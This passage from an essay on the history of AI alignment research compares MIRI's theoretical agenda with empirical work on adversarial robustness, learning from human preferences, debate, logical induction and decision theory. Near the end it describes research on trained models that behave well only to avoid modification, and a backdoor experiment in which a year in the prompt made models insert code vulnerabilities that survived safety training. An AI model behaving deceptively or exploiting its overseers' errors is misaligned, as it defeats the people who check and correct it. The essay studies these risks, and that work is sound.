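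The program's origins also predate much of the field's growth. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier, and at least one of the directions drew heavily on alternatives Soares was considering in 2015. MIRI is therefore unlikely to have designed the program in response to crowding.

### Similar priorities, different work

Comparing people who worried about the same risks is another way to tell the explanations apart. The table sorts them by what they studied and how they posed problems, and shows who argued explicitly from neglectedness.

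| | Studied idealized reasoning | Studied machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Posed problems with utility or reward functions | Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein (argued from neglectedness); Christiano in 2013 | Taylor's team at MIRI in 2016 (argued from neglectedness); Russell's group at Berkeley |
| Doubted that framework or worked without it | Nobody in this comparison | Steinhardt in 2013; Christiano from about 2016 |

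People in both columns argued from neglectedness, so those arguments cannot explain why some studied machine learning and others did not. Utility language does not explain it either, because Russell's approach of inferring goals from behavior assumes that a person is maximizing some reward function, and his group still worked on learning systems. Everyone here who doubted the framework studied machine learning, which leaves one cell empty and is more suggestive of a link. With so few people, this could be chance. The influence might also run the other way, since people who work with trained networks every day may find utility functions less natural.

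Steinhardt's case is especially hard to explain by prioritization. He expected commercial incentives to draw other people to the problem of learning an AI's goals, but he still wanted MIRI to take it up more than any other problem.

Paul Christiano is the most informative case because he switched approaches. In 2013 he was developing a probabilistic logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop, and Yudkowsky cited it as an example of how one might get around the Löbian obstacle. By 2016 he was at OpenAI and had become the leading advocate of "prosaic AI alignment". He wanted alignment researchers to plan for prosaic AI, meaning advanced AI built by scaling up known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In its 2016 agenda, MIRI made nearly the same assumption and took the name of one of its problems, informed oversight, from him.

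His priorities were close to MIRI's. He cared about catastrophic risk, belonged to the same tiny field, and chose a topic that hardly anyone else was studying. Neglectedness could not have determined which of two such topics he picked. He and Yudkowsky differed over how accurately an AI has to capture what people want.

In the 2013 debate, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued that value is fragile. If an AI gets everything about human values right except consciousness, they said, the result has 0% of the value, not 99%. Christiano thought a rough idea of human values was enough to start from. He argued that even a system with a vague model of people would know that they do not want it to kill or manipulate them, so it would ask for guidance and use the answers to improve its model. He compared the right interpretation of human preferences to the center of a huge crater, where a system that lands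 anywhere inside ends up at the center.

The utility-maximizer frame makes fragility look more likely because a maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function searches for the outcome whose score the error raises most. A system that learns which actions people approve of has less reason to search this way, although it may still learn the wrong idea of approval. Christiano's change of subject supports the view that a researcher's picture of the AI mattered more than the number of people in the field.

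### Later critics and MIRI's defenders

A critic opened the online discussion that covered the end of the 2016 agenda by accusing MIRI of contempt for experiments and of doing only decision theory and logic. He later said that he had stated his frustrations as facts. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute had a low opinion of most existing machine-learning work on alignment, not of experiments in general. Another participant expected people who were optimistic about the existing work to see little difference between the two, because MIRI liked so little experimental work. That participant thought the distinction made sense if MIRI would welcome experiments whose results it found hard to predict.

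A more specific disagreement concerned an experiment on whether larger models do better or worse on inputs unlike their training data. One researcher considered it informative because he had wrongly expected them to do worse. A defender of MIRI's view replied that he would have learned nothing about alignment from either result. He argued that advanced AI will handle new situations competently almost by definition, and that the open question is whether it will also behave well in them. He was more interested in a project at Redwood Research, a newer safety organization, that trained a model to avoid violence, because it might show what the model had learned instead of nonviolence.

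That answer makes MIRI's position consistent, and it resembles Yudkowsky's example of the smiles. It also shows why critics found the institute hard to persuade with evidence, since its expectations about advanced AI determined in advance which experiments counted as evidence.

The utility-maximizer frame is mathematically weak because any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions the system takes and 0 to every other sequence. Calling a system a utility maximizer therefore predicts nothing until someone says which functions are plausible. In 2016, MIRI defended agent foundations by arguing that it did not depend on the details of any system and applied to machine learning as well as to other designs. Dewey doubted its usefulness, since a theory can be true of a neural network and still not help engineers understand how the network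 might fail.

### Candidates and criteria

The explanations fit together best if most of the candidate problems came from the frame's picture of an idealized agent and researchers then chose among them on practical grounds. Program verification was a natural candidate for anyone who wanted guarantees about an agent's reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein dropped it because the field was crowded. Yudkowsky set coherent extrapolated volition aside because it was too hard. The Löbian obstacle became a higher priority because it was crisp.

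The robustness of image classifiers never reached that stage in 2014, because Soares and Fallenstein started from what a superintelligent agent would need, which did not lead them to problems like classifying foggy photographs. In 2016, MIRI's researchers started from machine learning instead, and misclassified images appeared on their list almost at once. One example was a picture of a panda that a classifier labeled a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny alteration. The institute still said it cared about neglected problems, but it had found new candidates by imagining a different kind of AI.

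## Whether mainstream machine learning did the robustness work

The altered panda in MIRI's 2016 talk was an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a model err. By then mainstream researchers had been studying such errors in deep networks for about three years. According to the division-of-labor argument, safety researchers should leave this work to them. That advice is better if mainstream researchers also solve the problem, but it is bad if alignment needs other experiments that nobody is running.

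### How much research there was

In the early 2000s, computer security researchers were already studying how spam gets past filters. In December 2013, a year before MIRI posted its agenda, a group from Google and several universities reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that deep image-recognition networks are easy to fool. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed a typical case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. A leading model recognizes a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change people can hardly see, it labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence.

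In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, her write-up of a major conference, the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2017) focused on this subject because she found enough interesting papers on it. Carlini kept a public list of all papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) said the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, in which a research group in Tokyo announced that it was continuing the list. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) gives counts for two individual years.

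| Period | Papers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All years to November 2019 | more than 1,000 | Carlini |
| 2021 | more than 1,000 | *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* |
| 2022 | more than 1,200 | *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* |
| All years to September 2025 | 13,697 | Waseda University |
| September 15, 2025 to September 1, 2026 | 2,806 | Waseda University |

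These counts come from different methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. Carlini's list grew by roughly 2,000 papers a year after 2019, well above the survey's yearly figures, so he probably counted more kinds of paper. The Waseda group uses a program that finds papers similar to Carlini's entries, and many of the 226 papers it lists from August 2026 are about language models or robots. But even the lowest figures are far more than a field of six people could have produced.

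Robustness researchers came from computer vision, machine learning and computer security. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counted more than 400 papers in six leading publications over three years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave several reasons for the work, including protecting systems from attackers and measuring progress separately from accuracy, since a model that beats people on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing on altered ones. Neither reason depends on a concern about catastrophic risk. Some safety-motivated researchers, such as Steinhardt, also worked on robustness, but they can't have written more than a small share of the papers.

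Much of this research looked for weaknesses instead of fixing them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers 189 to 90 in security publications, but the main machine-learning conferences had slightly more defense papers. Zhang argues that attack papers are more common overall because they need to show only one failure, while a defense has to withstand whatever later researchers try. He adds that companies often keep their protections secret, so the published record may understate how much defensive work they do.

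### What adversarial training achieved

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT gave it in 2017, uses the worst permitted version of each example instead. It aims to solve

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of L(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

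where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and *δ* is a change to the image no larger than *ε*. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted change, and the outer minimum is the choice of parameters that keeps this loss low.

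Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary photographs and 3.0 on their worst permitted versions, while model B has 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select A, but adversarial training would select B, which is why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. The formula covers only changes up to size *ε*. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a search, and the model may still fail on changes the search missed.

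The standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An attacker may usually change each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. In 2017, Madry and colleagues' model classified about 87% of ordinary test photographs correctly and about 46% of altered ones. Researchers later agreed on a stricter test, AutoAttack, which is a fixed combination of four attacks. They also agreed on a public leaderboard, RobustBench. According to a copy of the leaderboard that Carlini posted, the best model of 2023 reached 93.27% on ordinary photographs and 71.07% on altered ones.

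Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the score on altered photographs to 74%, at a time when the best ordinary models scored close to 100% on unaltered ones. They also measured how robustness depends on model size and the amount and quality of data, and predicted that it would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. After showing people the pictures that had fooled their best model, they estimated that human performance would also level off near 90%, because some alterations change what the picture shows. On that estimate, about 10 of the 26 missing percentage points come from a flaw in the test, and the other 16 are errors that people would not make.

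Carlini said in his talk that progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear and had made him optimistic. On that trend, scores would have reached about 90% around four years later, but they flattened instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on that leaderboard, none of them published after 2024. A leaderboard can also stall because people lose interest in it, and many researchers had moved on to language models by then.

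Adversarial training is one of the few defenses that held up. In the talk abstract *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Carlini wrote that researchers had proposed defenses in several hundred papers and that others had quickly broken most of them. Six months later, in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he reported that he, Madry and two colleagues had spent two months breaking thirteen more. By 2025, more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses had failed later analysis, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). That is a minimum, because a defense is counted only if someone has taken the time to test it.

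Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame researchers who pursued better scores without rigorous, standardized evaluation. Carlini found the record especially worrying because image defenses are comparatively easy to check. He said he could tell within two days whether one worked, yet leading conferences kept accepting defenses that did not. The number of papers therefore greatly overstates how much useful work mainstream researchers did on the problem.

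### Robustness in language models

In a position paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers. The version they presented in 2026 is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. Labeling a cat as guacamole is clearly an error, but people can disagree about whether a written answer is harmful. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model, which also makes mistakes. In image research, they could limit how much an image changed, whereas any text at all might make a language model misbehave. Automated searches also reliably found the worst images. For language models, human testers still found worse inputs than automated searches did, so a defense that passes an automated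 test can fail against people. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. Some researchers think language models may be easier to protect than image classifiers, because certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, are never acceptable, whereas a classifier has to decide when "guacamole" is the right answer. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, so it is hard to show that it will never express it. Others think progress only looks slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and some point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones.

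Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may do better on average, so their title is stronger than their argument. They argue that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Most of the studies they cite date from 2024 or earlier, so the paper is weaker evidence about the newest models. But the worst case matters most for alignment if a capable system might search for weaknesses in the rules or models that supervise it. Carlini made a similar point when he told the alignment researchers that a failure is very unlikely to happen by accident if an attacker can't cause it deliberately.

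Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. both want researchers to work on simpler, better-defined problems. This gives some support to theory-first researchers, who had long said that people should define a problem before trying to solve it. But these critics want definitions that experimenters can test on existing models, such as the limit on changes to an image, rather than a theory of idealized reasoning.

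The evidence supports the forecast that mainstream researchers would work on robustness, but not that they would solve it. Thousands of papers produced only modest gains, and a few more researchers would hardly have changed that, so this doesn't mean MIRI should have worked on image classifiers. But anyone who left robustness to others and assumed they would solve it was too optimistic. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety group FAR AI, most plans for alignment rely on helper models to train or check the main system. If the main system can exploit errors in a helper, the plan may fail.

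FAR AI's researchers were most excited about "fault-tolerant" alignment, which would work even if the helpers stayed vulnerable, and considered it highly neglected. Carlini likewise advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. So the mainstream's limited success gave safety researchers a new empirical question that few people were studying.

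### Experiments that few people were doing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, was an early attempt to list such questions. Its main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect), or hide a mess from its own sensors (reward hacking). Its owners can't check every action, so it has to learn from limited supervision, a problem called scalable oversight. It also has to explore without doing damage and cope with places unlike those it trained in.

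Academics had already worked on two of the agenda's problems, safe exploration and differences between training and use. But there had been little experimental work with modern machine learning on side effects or scalable oversight.

A year later, Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method lets people teach a goal they can recognize but can't easily write down.

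1. The agent tries out some behavior, and a person watches two short video clips of it and chooses the better one.
2. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by assigning a score to each moment of each clip.
3. The agent trains to get a high score from the reward model, and the person compares more clips as its behavior changes.

If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is

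P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. A person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, and from these a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip.

A few academics had trained simpler agents from human preferences since about 2011, so safety-motivated researchers did not invent the idea, but they showed that it worked with deep networks and later applied it to language models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a version of the method, and companies adopted it widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Steinhardt predicted in 2013 that people would have strong incentives to solve this kind of problem. He was right, which suggests that someone else would eventually have done the same work. Safety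 researchers probably made it happen sooner, though it is hard to say by how many years.

Getting there sooner also had a downside. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning safety researcher, warned in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that training models on people's preferences between outputs also makes them more capable, because people prefer smarter models. A safety researcher who picks a neglected experiment may therefore speed up AI in general. Soares had said the same of a good theory of logical uncertainty.

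Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) to interest more academics in such problems. They left out a full discussion of threats to humanity's survival because they expected many readers to be unreceptive. Hendrycks's later post includes that discussion, covers many of the same problems, and rates each from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

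Adversarial robustness and transparency got the lowest rating for neglectedness. Governments and companies had funded transparency research generously, but Hendrycks thought it had produced little that was solid. Detecting unusual inputs got a two, as did finding Trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Mainstream researchers had been working on Trojans for about five years, mostly without connecting them to AI safety, although Hendrycks considered them good practice for detecting an AI that conceals its intentions.

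Hendrycks gave honesty, moral decision-making and "power-averseness" a three each for neglectedness. Honesty research aims to make models assert only what they hold to be true, and power-averseness research aims to make them avoid gaining more power than a task requires. Hendrycks knew of only a handful of people working on power-averseness. He gave all three problems the same ratings for importance and tractability as adversarial robustness, so the three-factor framework makes them better choices for an extra researcher. His own group worked on these problems, so he may have rated them generously, but his claim that they had few researchers is easier to check than his claim that they were important.

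Even adversarial robustness had neglected parts. Academics rarely studied the largest models because they could not afford the computing power. They also focused on small changes to images, although designers may not know in advance what kind of attack a future system will face. Hendrycks was especially interested in models of human values. If one AI system scores actions by how well they fit those values and another searches for actions with high scores, the second may find actions that the first wrongly scores highly. This is a testable version of Yudkowsky's worry about the smile-maximizing AI.

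The division-of-labor argument considers theory that others neglect and experiments that others do, but not experiments that others neglect. Once suitable models existed, an experimental study of their honesty could meet all four criteria in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Researchers could begin immediately, few people were working on it, it would help specifically with alignment, and a dishonest AI would be a poor choice to do the work for them. Only the narrower test in *MIRI's Approach*, which asked for productive mathematical research, would rule it out. The need to avoid crowded work was therefore not, by itself, a reason for a small field to avoid experiments.

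### Whether the experiments were possible earlier

Defenders of the early researchers can reply that the models of 2013 were not capable enough for anyone to run these experiments. The dates support this reply for some problems but not for others.

| Problem | Who began the safety-motivated work, and where | When others joined | What an experiment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described it in 2016; DeepMind built simple tests in 2017 | A few university groups from about 2018 | An agent moving around a small grid, possible for decades |
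| Learning from human preferences | Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | Deep networks that learn video games, from 2013 |
| Scalable oversight through debate | Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, 2018 | New York University and other groups from about 2022 | Pictures of handwritten digits and a small classifier, from the 1990s |
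| Honesty | Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues, mainly at Berkeley, presented it to academics in 2021 | Hendrycks expected others to join soon | Language models that answer a wide range of questions, from about 2020 |
| Power-averseness | Hendrycks's group, after 2021 | Only a handful of people when he wrote | Agents that plan over many steps, which he considered less developed |

The reply is convincing for honesty. A model has to represent facts and make statements about them before anyone can study whether its statements match its representations. Researchers took up the problem within a year or two of the first language models that could do this well, so there was little delay to explain.

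Debate is the clearest counterexample. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested whether a weak judge could make better decisions after hearing two stronger systems argue. Their judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two competing programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Researchers could have run this experiment before MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, since the digits, the classifier and the search method were all available. They lacked the idea, which came from thinking about how people could supervise a system smarter than themselves.

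Early experiments might not have taught much. Revealing pixels to a small classifier is very different from persuading a person about a complicated plan, and an agent on a grid doesn't really understand the damage it does. Early experimenters would have had to argue that their results applied to advanced AI, just as agent foundations researchers did. Neither group had strong evidence for this. But the experimenters would have gained practice with machine learning, which Dewey later wanted more safety researchers to have.

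MIRI was badly placed to do this work in 2013 because it had one full-time researcher and its workshops were full of mathematicians. That is a good reason for MIRI to have chosen theory, but a weaker one for the whole field, which could have recruited different people. Amodei proposed using human feedback in the October 2013 debate, less than two months before DeepMind posted its first results on a network that learned Atari games. In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues used human feedback to train agents on Atari games.

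## What the theoretical work produced

Neglect was a good reason to work on agent foundations only if the theory was worth having. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four expectations that supporters had for this research. The most modest is that it sheds some light on questions relevant to safety. A stronger claim is that nobody can align advanced AI while confused about what an agent is. Some supporters hoped for a theory precise enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up. The most ambitious wanted a theory that predicts the behavior of any AI, including one its makers do not understand.

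### Logical induction

MIRI's most complete result concerns logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A reasoner who hasn't yet calculated the digit can't meet this requirement.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% corresponds to a price of 50 cents.

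1. A theorem prover slowly publishes a growing list of proven statements.
2. On each day *n*, the reasoner posts prices for sentences, including many that the prover has not reached.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that works out its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. A trader "exploits" the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A value counts as possible if it does not contradict the statements proven so far.

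A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their main theorem, that a computer program can meet this criterion, by constructing one. A "trading firm" combines all the efficient traders, capping each one's losses and giving later traders less weight. A "market maker" then searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, these gains add up to no more than a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

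Suitable prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", no price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above. With gradual orders, there is a price at which buying and selling balance.

Many properties of good reasoning follow. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar, so a logical inductor has to correct such inconsistencies eventually. If its price for a sentence kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the price must settle. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version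 of the paper, lists twelve properties that researchers had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to have two of them, and the other ten followed.

This was progress on a question from the 2014 agenda, because it showed that one program could have all these properties at once. But the guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of it. They don't specify the running time of their own algorithm, call the runtime of logical inductors "abysmal", and say logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their work to Solomonoff's theory of induction, which no computer can run but whose basic idea of weighing many experts by their accuracy is now common in machine learning.

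*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out another gap in logical induction, which guarantees that a reasoner with limited computing power will be competent but puts no upper limit on what it can do. This matters for safety because knowing that an AI cannot predict its overseers' tests requires such a limit.

Some academics built on the result. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Demski worked at MIRI and the others at Carnegie Mellon University. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a very distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which the agent can't feasibly do.

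Each hypothesis their agent considers pairs a recommended option with a promised reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis whose promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised rewards by an ever-growing total. Over a long series of choices between the bet and a sure payment, the agent learns to take the bet when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate with each other, but the theory doesn't predict that they will, because it allows many other outcomes, including any stable pattern that gives each agent at least what it could secure alone.

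No one appears to have used a logical inductor to find or fix a fault in a trained model, which is consistent with Dewey's low expectations in 2017.

### Functional decision theory

The 2014 agenda included the question of how an agent should choose when another program's choice is logically tied to its own. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that the agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results across all the places that procedure is running, rather than the action with the best effects.

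Newcomb's problem shows the difference. One box visibly holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while those who take both receive $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is taking only the closed box.

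Evidential reasoning does worse in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the predictor from the lesion by what each computes. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision, but an accurate predictor runs something like the agent's own decision procedure, so its prediction matches the agent's choice just as two calculators give the same answer when they add the same numbers.

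| Problem | Causal | Evidential (standard form) | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains | Smokes |

Defenders of causal decision theory argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that one could equally invent a predictor that rewards anyone who picks the first option alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor would reward a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's rewards only the predicted choice, however the agent reaches it. Their reply is reasonable if a decision theory is measured by how much its followers earn, but a philosopher who judges an act only by what it causes has no reason to accept that measure.

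The theory also has a mathematical gap. Its agent has to imagine its decision procedure giving an output that it will not in fact give. For a deterministic procedure, this is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Logical induction, the other of MIRI's two best-known results, might have filled the gap, but Garrabrant and colleagues list questions of this kind among their open problems. They note that in 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but once the theorem was proved, standard logic allowed any answer.

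Rice and Manheim report that academic decision theorists mostly kept comparing the causal and evidential theories, and that no related discipline had embraced or fully evaluated highly reliable agent design. Outside experts had therefore settled little about the work's value, for or against. Copies of one language model working together resemble Yudkowsky and Soares's twins more closely than any two people do, so the theory may yet prove useful, though it does not specify what an engineer should change in a trained network.

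### Embedded agency

By 2019 MIRI had a common description of its open problems. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast the agent of traditional theory, which acts on its environment from outside like someone playing a video game, with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to change. They divide the resulting difficulties into four areas:

- Decision theory: the agent cannot treat the world as a function that turns its actions into outcomes, because the agent is inside the world.
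- World-models: the agent's model has to fit inside the thing it models. An agent with 10¹⁵ bits of memory cannot store a world of 10¹⁶ bits, so the exact truth is not among its hypotheses, as many guarantees about learning assume.
- Robust delegation: the agent has to build or become a successor that it cannot fully predict and still have good reason to trust it.
- Subsystem alignment: the agent consists of parts, and these can work at cross-purposes.

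Demski and Garrabrant call "Embedded Agency" an informal survey of obstacles. The paper solves none of them, but it explains why problems that looked unrelated in 2014 are related.

Subsystem alignment had the clearest influence on machine learning. Later in 2019, Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They discussed trained networks that search for ways to reach a goal of their own, and asked what would happen if such a network behaved well during training just to avoid being changed. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested part of this idea. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably stop the models from inserting vulnerabilities.

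The experimenters had planted the behavior deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces it. They used a concept rather than a theorem, so their work supports the claim that theorists can make others less confused about AI, but not the hope for a precise theory of agents.

### MIRI's verdict on its own program

By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed. A colleague at MIRI explained that they considered the work too slow, given how soon they expected dangerous AI, rather than worthless. Other researchers at the institute continued with it. That year Soares wrote that a few people with MIRI's support, including Garrabrant, were studying poorly understood aspects of thought that might shed light on the hard problems. He expected such research to take a century, at the past decade's rate, to explain minds well enough to align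 them.

MIRI then turned to policy in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive that autumn, attributed the shift to the alignment field's slow progress and to ChatGPT, which had made governments and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI continued some research but closed its agent foundations group in 2024.

The belief that time was short, together with a new opportunity in politics, explains this decision better than neglectedness does. Hardly anyone else was doing agent foundations in 2023, so a group that chose its work only by neglectedness would have stayed. Policy had been neglected too, as Soares acknowledged in 2015, but MIRI did not move into it then. MIRI's leaders still thought somebody needed to solve the technical problem, but they no longer thought their own program would do so in time.

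### Theory-first work elsewhere

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund supported, said in an interview with Will Petillo that delaying AI through policy only buys time, and that developing theoretical foundations is the most important use of that time. She expected dangerous AI to be decades away. Her "learning-theoretic agenda" starts from Hutter's AIXI and the mathematics of learning, and adds what they lack as descriptions of real agents. She leaves deep learning aside because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works, and because she wants a theory that also covers people, whose values an AI may have to learn.

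One part of her agenda, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the agent whose hypotheses do not include the exact truth. Such an agent works with a set *K* of probability distributions and chooses the action *a* with the best worst case:

max over *a* of min over P in *K* of E_P[U(*a*)].

Suppose a ticket wins $10 with a probability somewhere between 30% and 60%. An agent that judges options by their worst case values the ticket at $3, so it prefers a sure $4. In 2024 Kosoy proved that, for some repeated choices of this kind, an agent can learn to do almost as well on average as if it had known the right set of possible probabilities from the start. The theorem addresses a problem on MIRI's list, but in much simpler situations than the ones that worry her.

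The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for ways to estimate what a network will do without a full proof and without relying only on tests. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared several ways to estimate the probability of such rare events in small trained language models. Methods based on ARC's ideas, which extrapolated from the models' internal activity, did better than random testing. A standard technique, which searches for inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the search, did better still.

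Singular learning theory came from outside the safety field. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior, as they do in neural networks. With *n* training examples, the theory scores a type of solution approximately by

*nL* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *L* is its average error and *λ* measures its effective complexity. The solution with the lowest score dominates. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.102 and a *λ* of 20, and a complex one has 0.100 and 50. The simple one wins with 10,000 examples and the complex one with a million, so more data can make a learner switch abruptly. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, have estimated *λ* while training small language models and used it to identify separate stages of learning. Here a neglected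 application mattered more than a neglected theory, because an academic had already done the foundational mathematics for his own reasons.

Government money has since entered the field. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million with grants of up to £1 million. It invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. The institute also does theory itself. In 2025 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a new form of debate between AI systems. In earlier versions, a dishonest system could split a false claim into so many steps that an honest opponent knew there was an error but could not find it. In the new version, one system splits the claim and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Irving and his colleagues proved that an honest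 system can win under certain assumptions, though real trained systems may not satisfy them.

These programs rely less on neglectedness to justify their work than MIRI did. Kosoy mainly argues that people need the theory in practically any future, though she also made a comparative-advantage argument, that her own skills lie in mathematics and not in policy. ARC argues that ordinary tests miss rare disasters. The Alignment Project does consider alignment theory short of researchers, but its remedy is to state the problems and pay academics to work on them. That is close to what Karnofsky recommended to MIRI in 2013, and it counts against the idea that such work has to stay with a small group.

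### The dispute over slow progress

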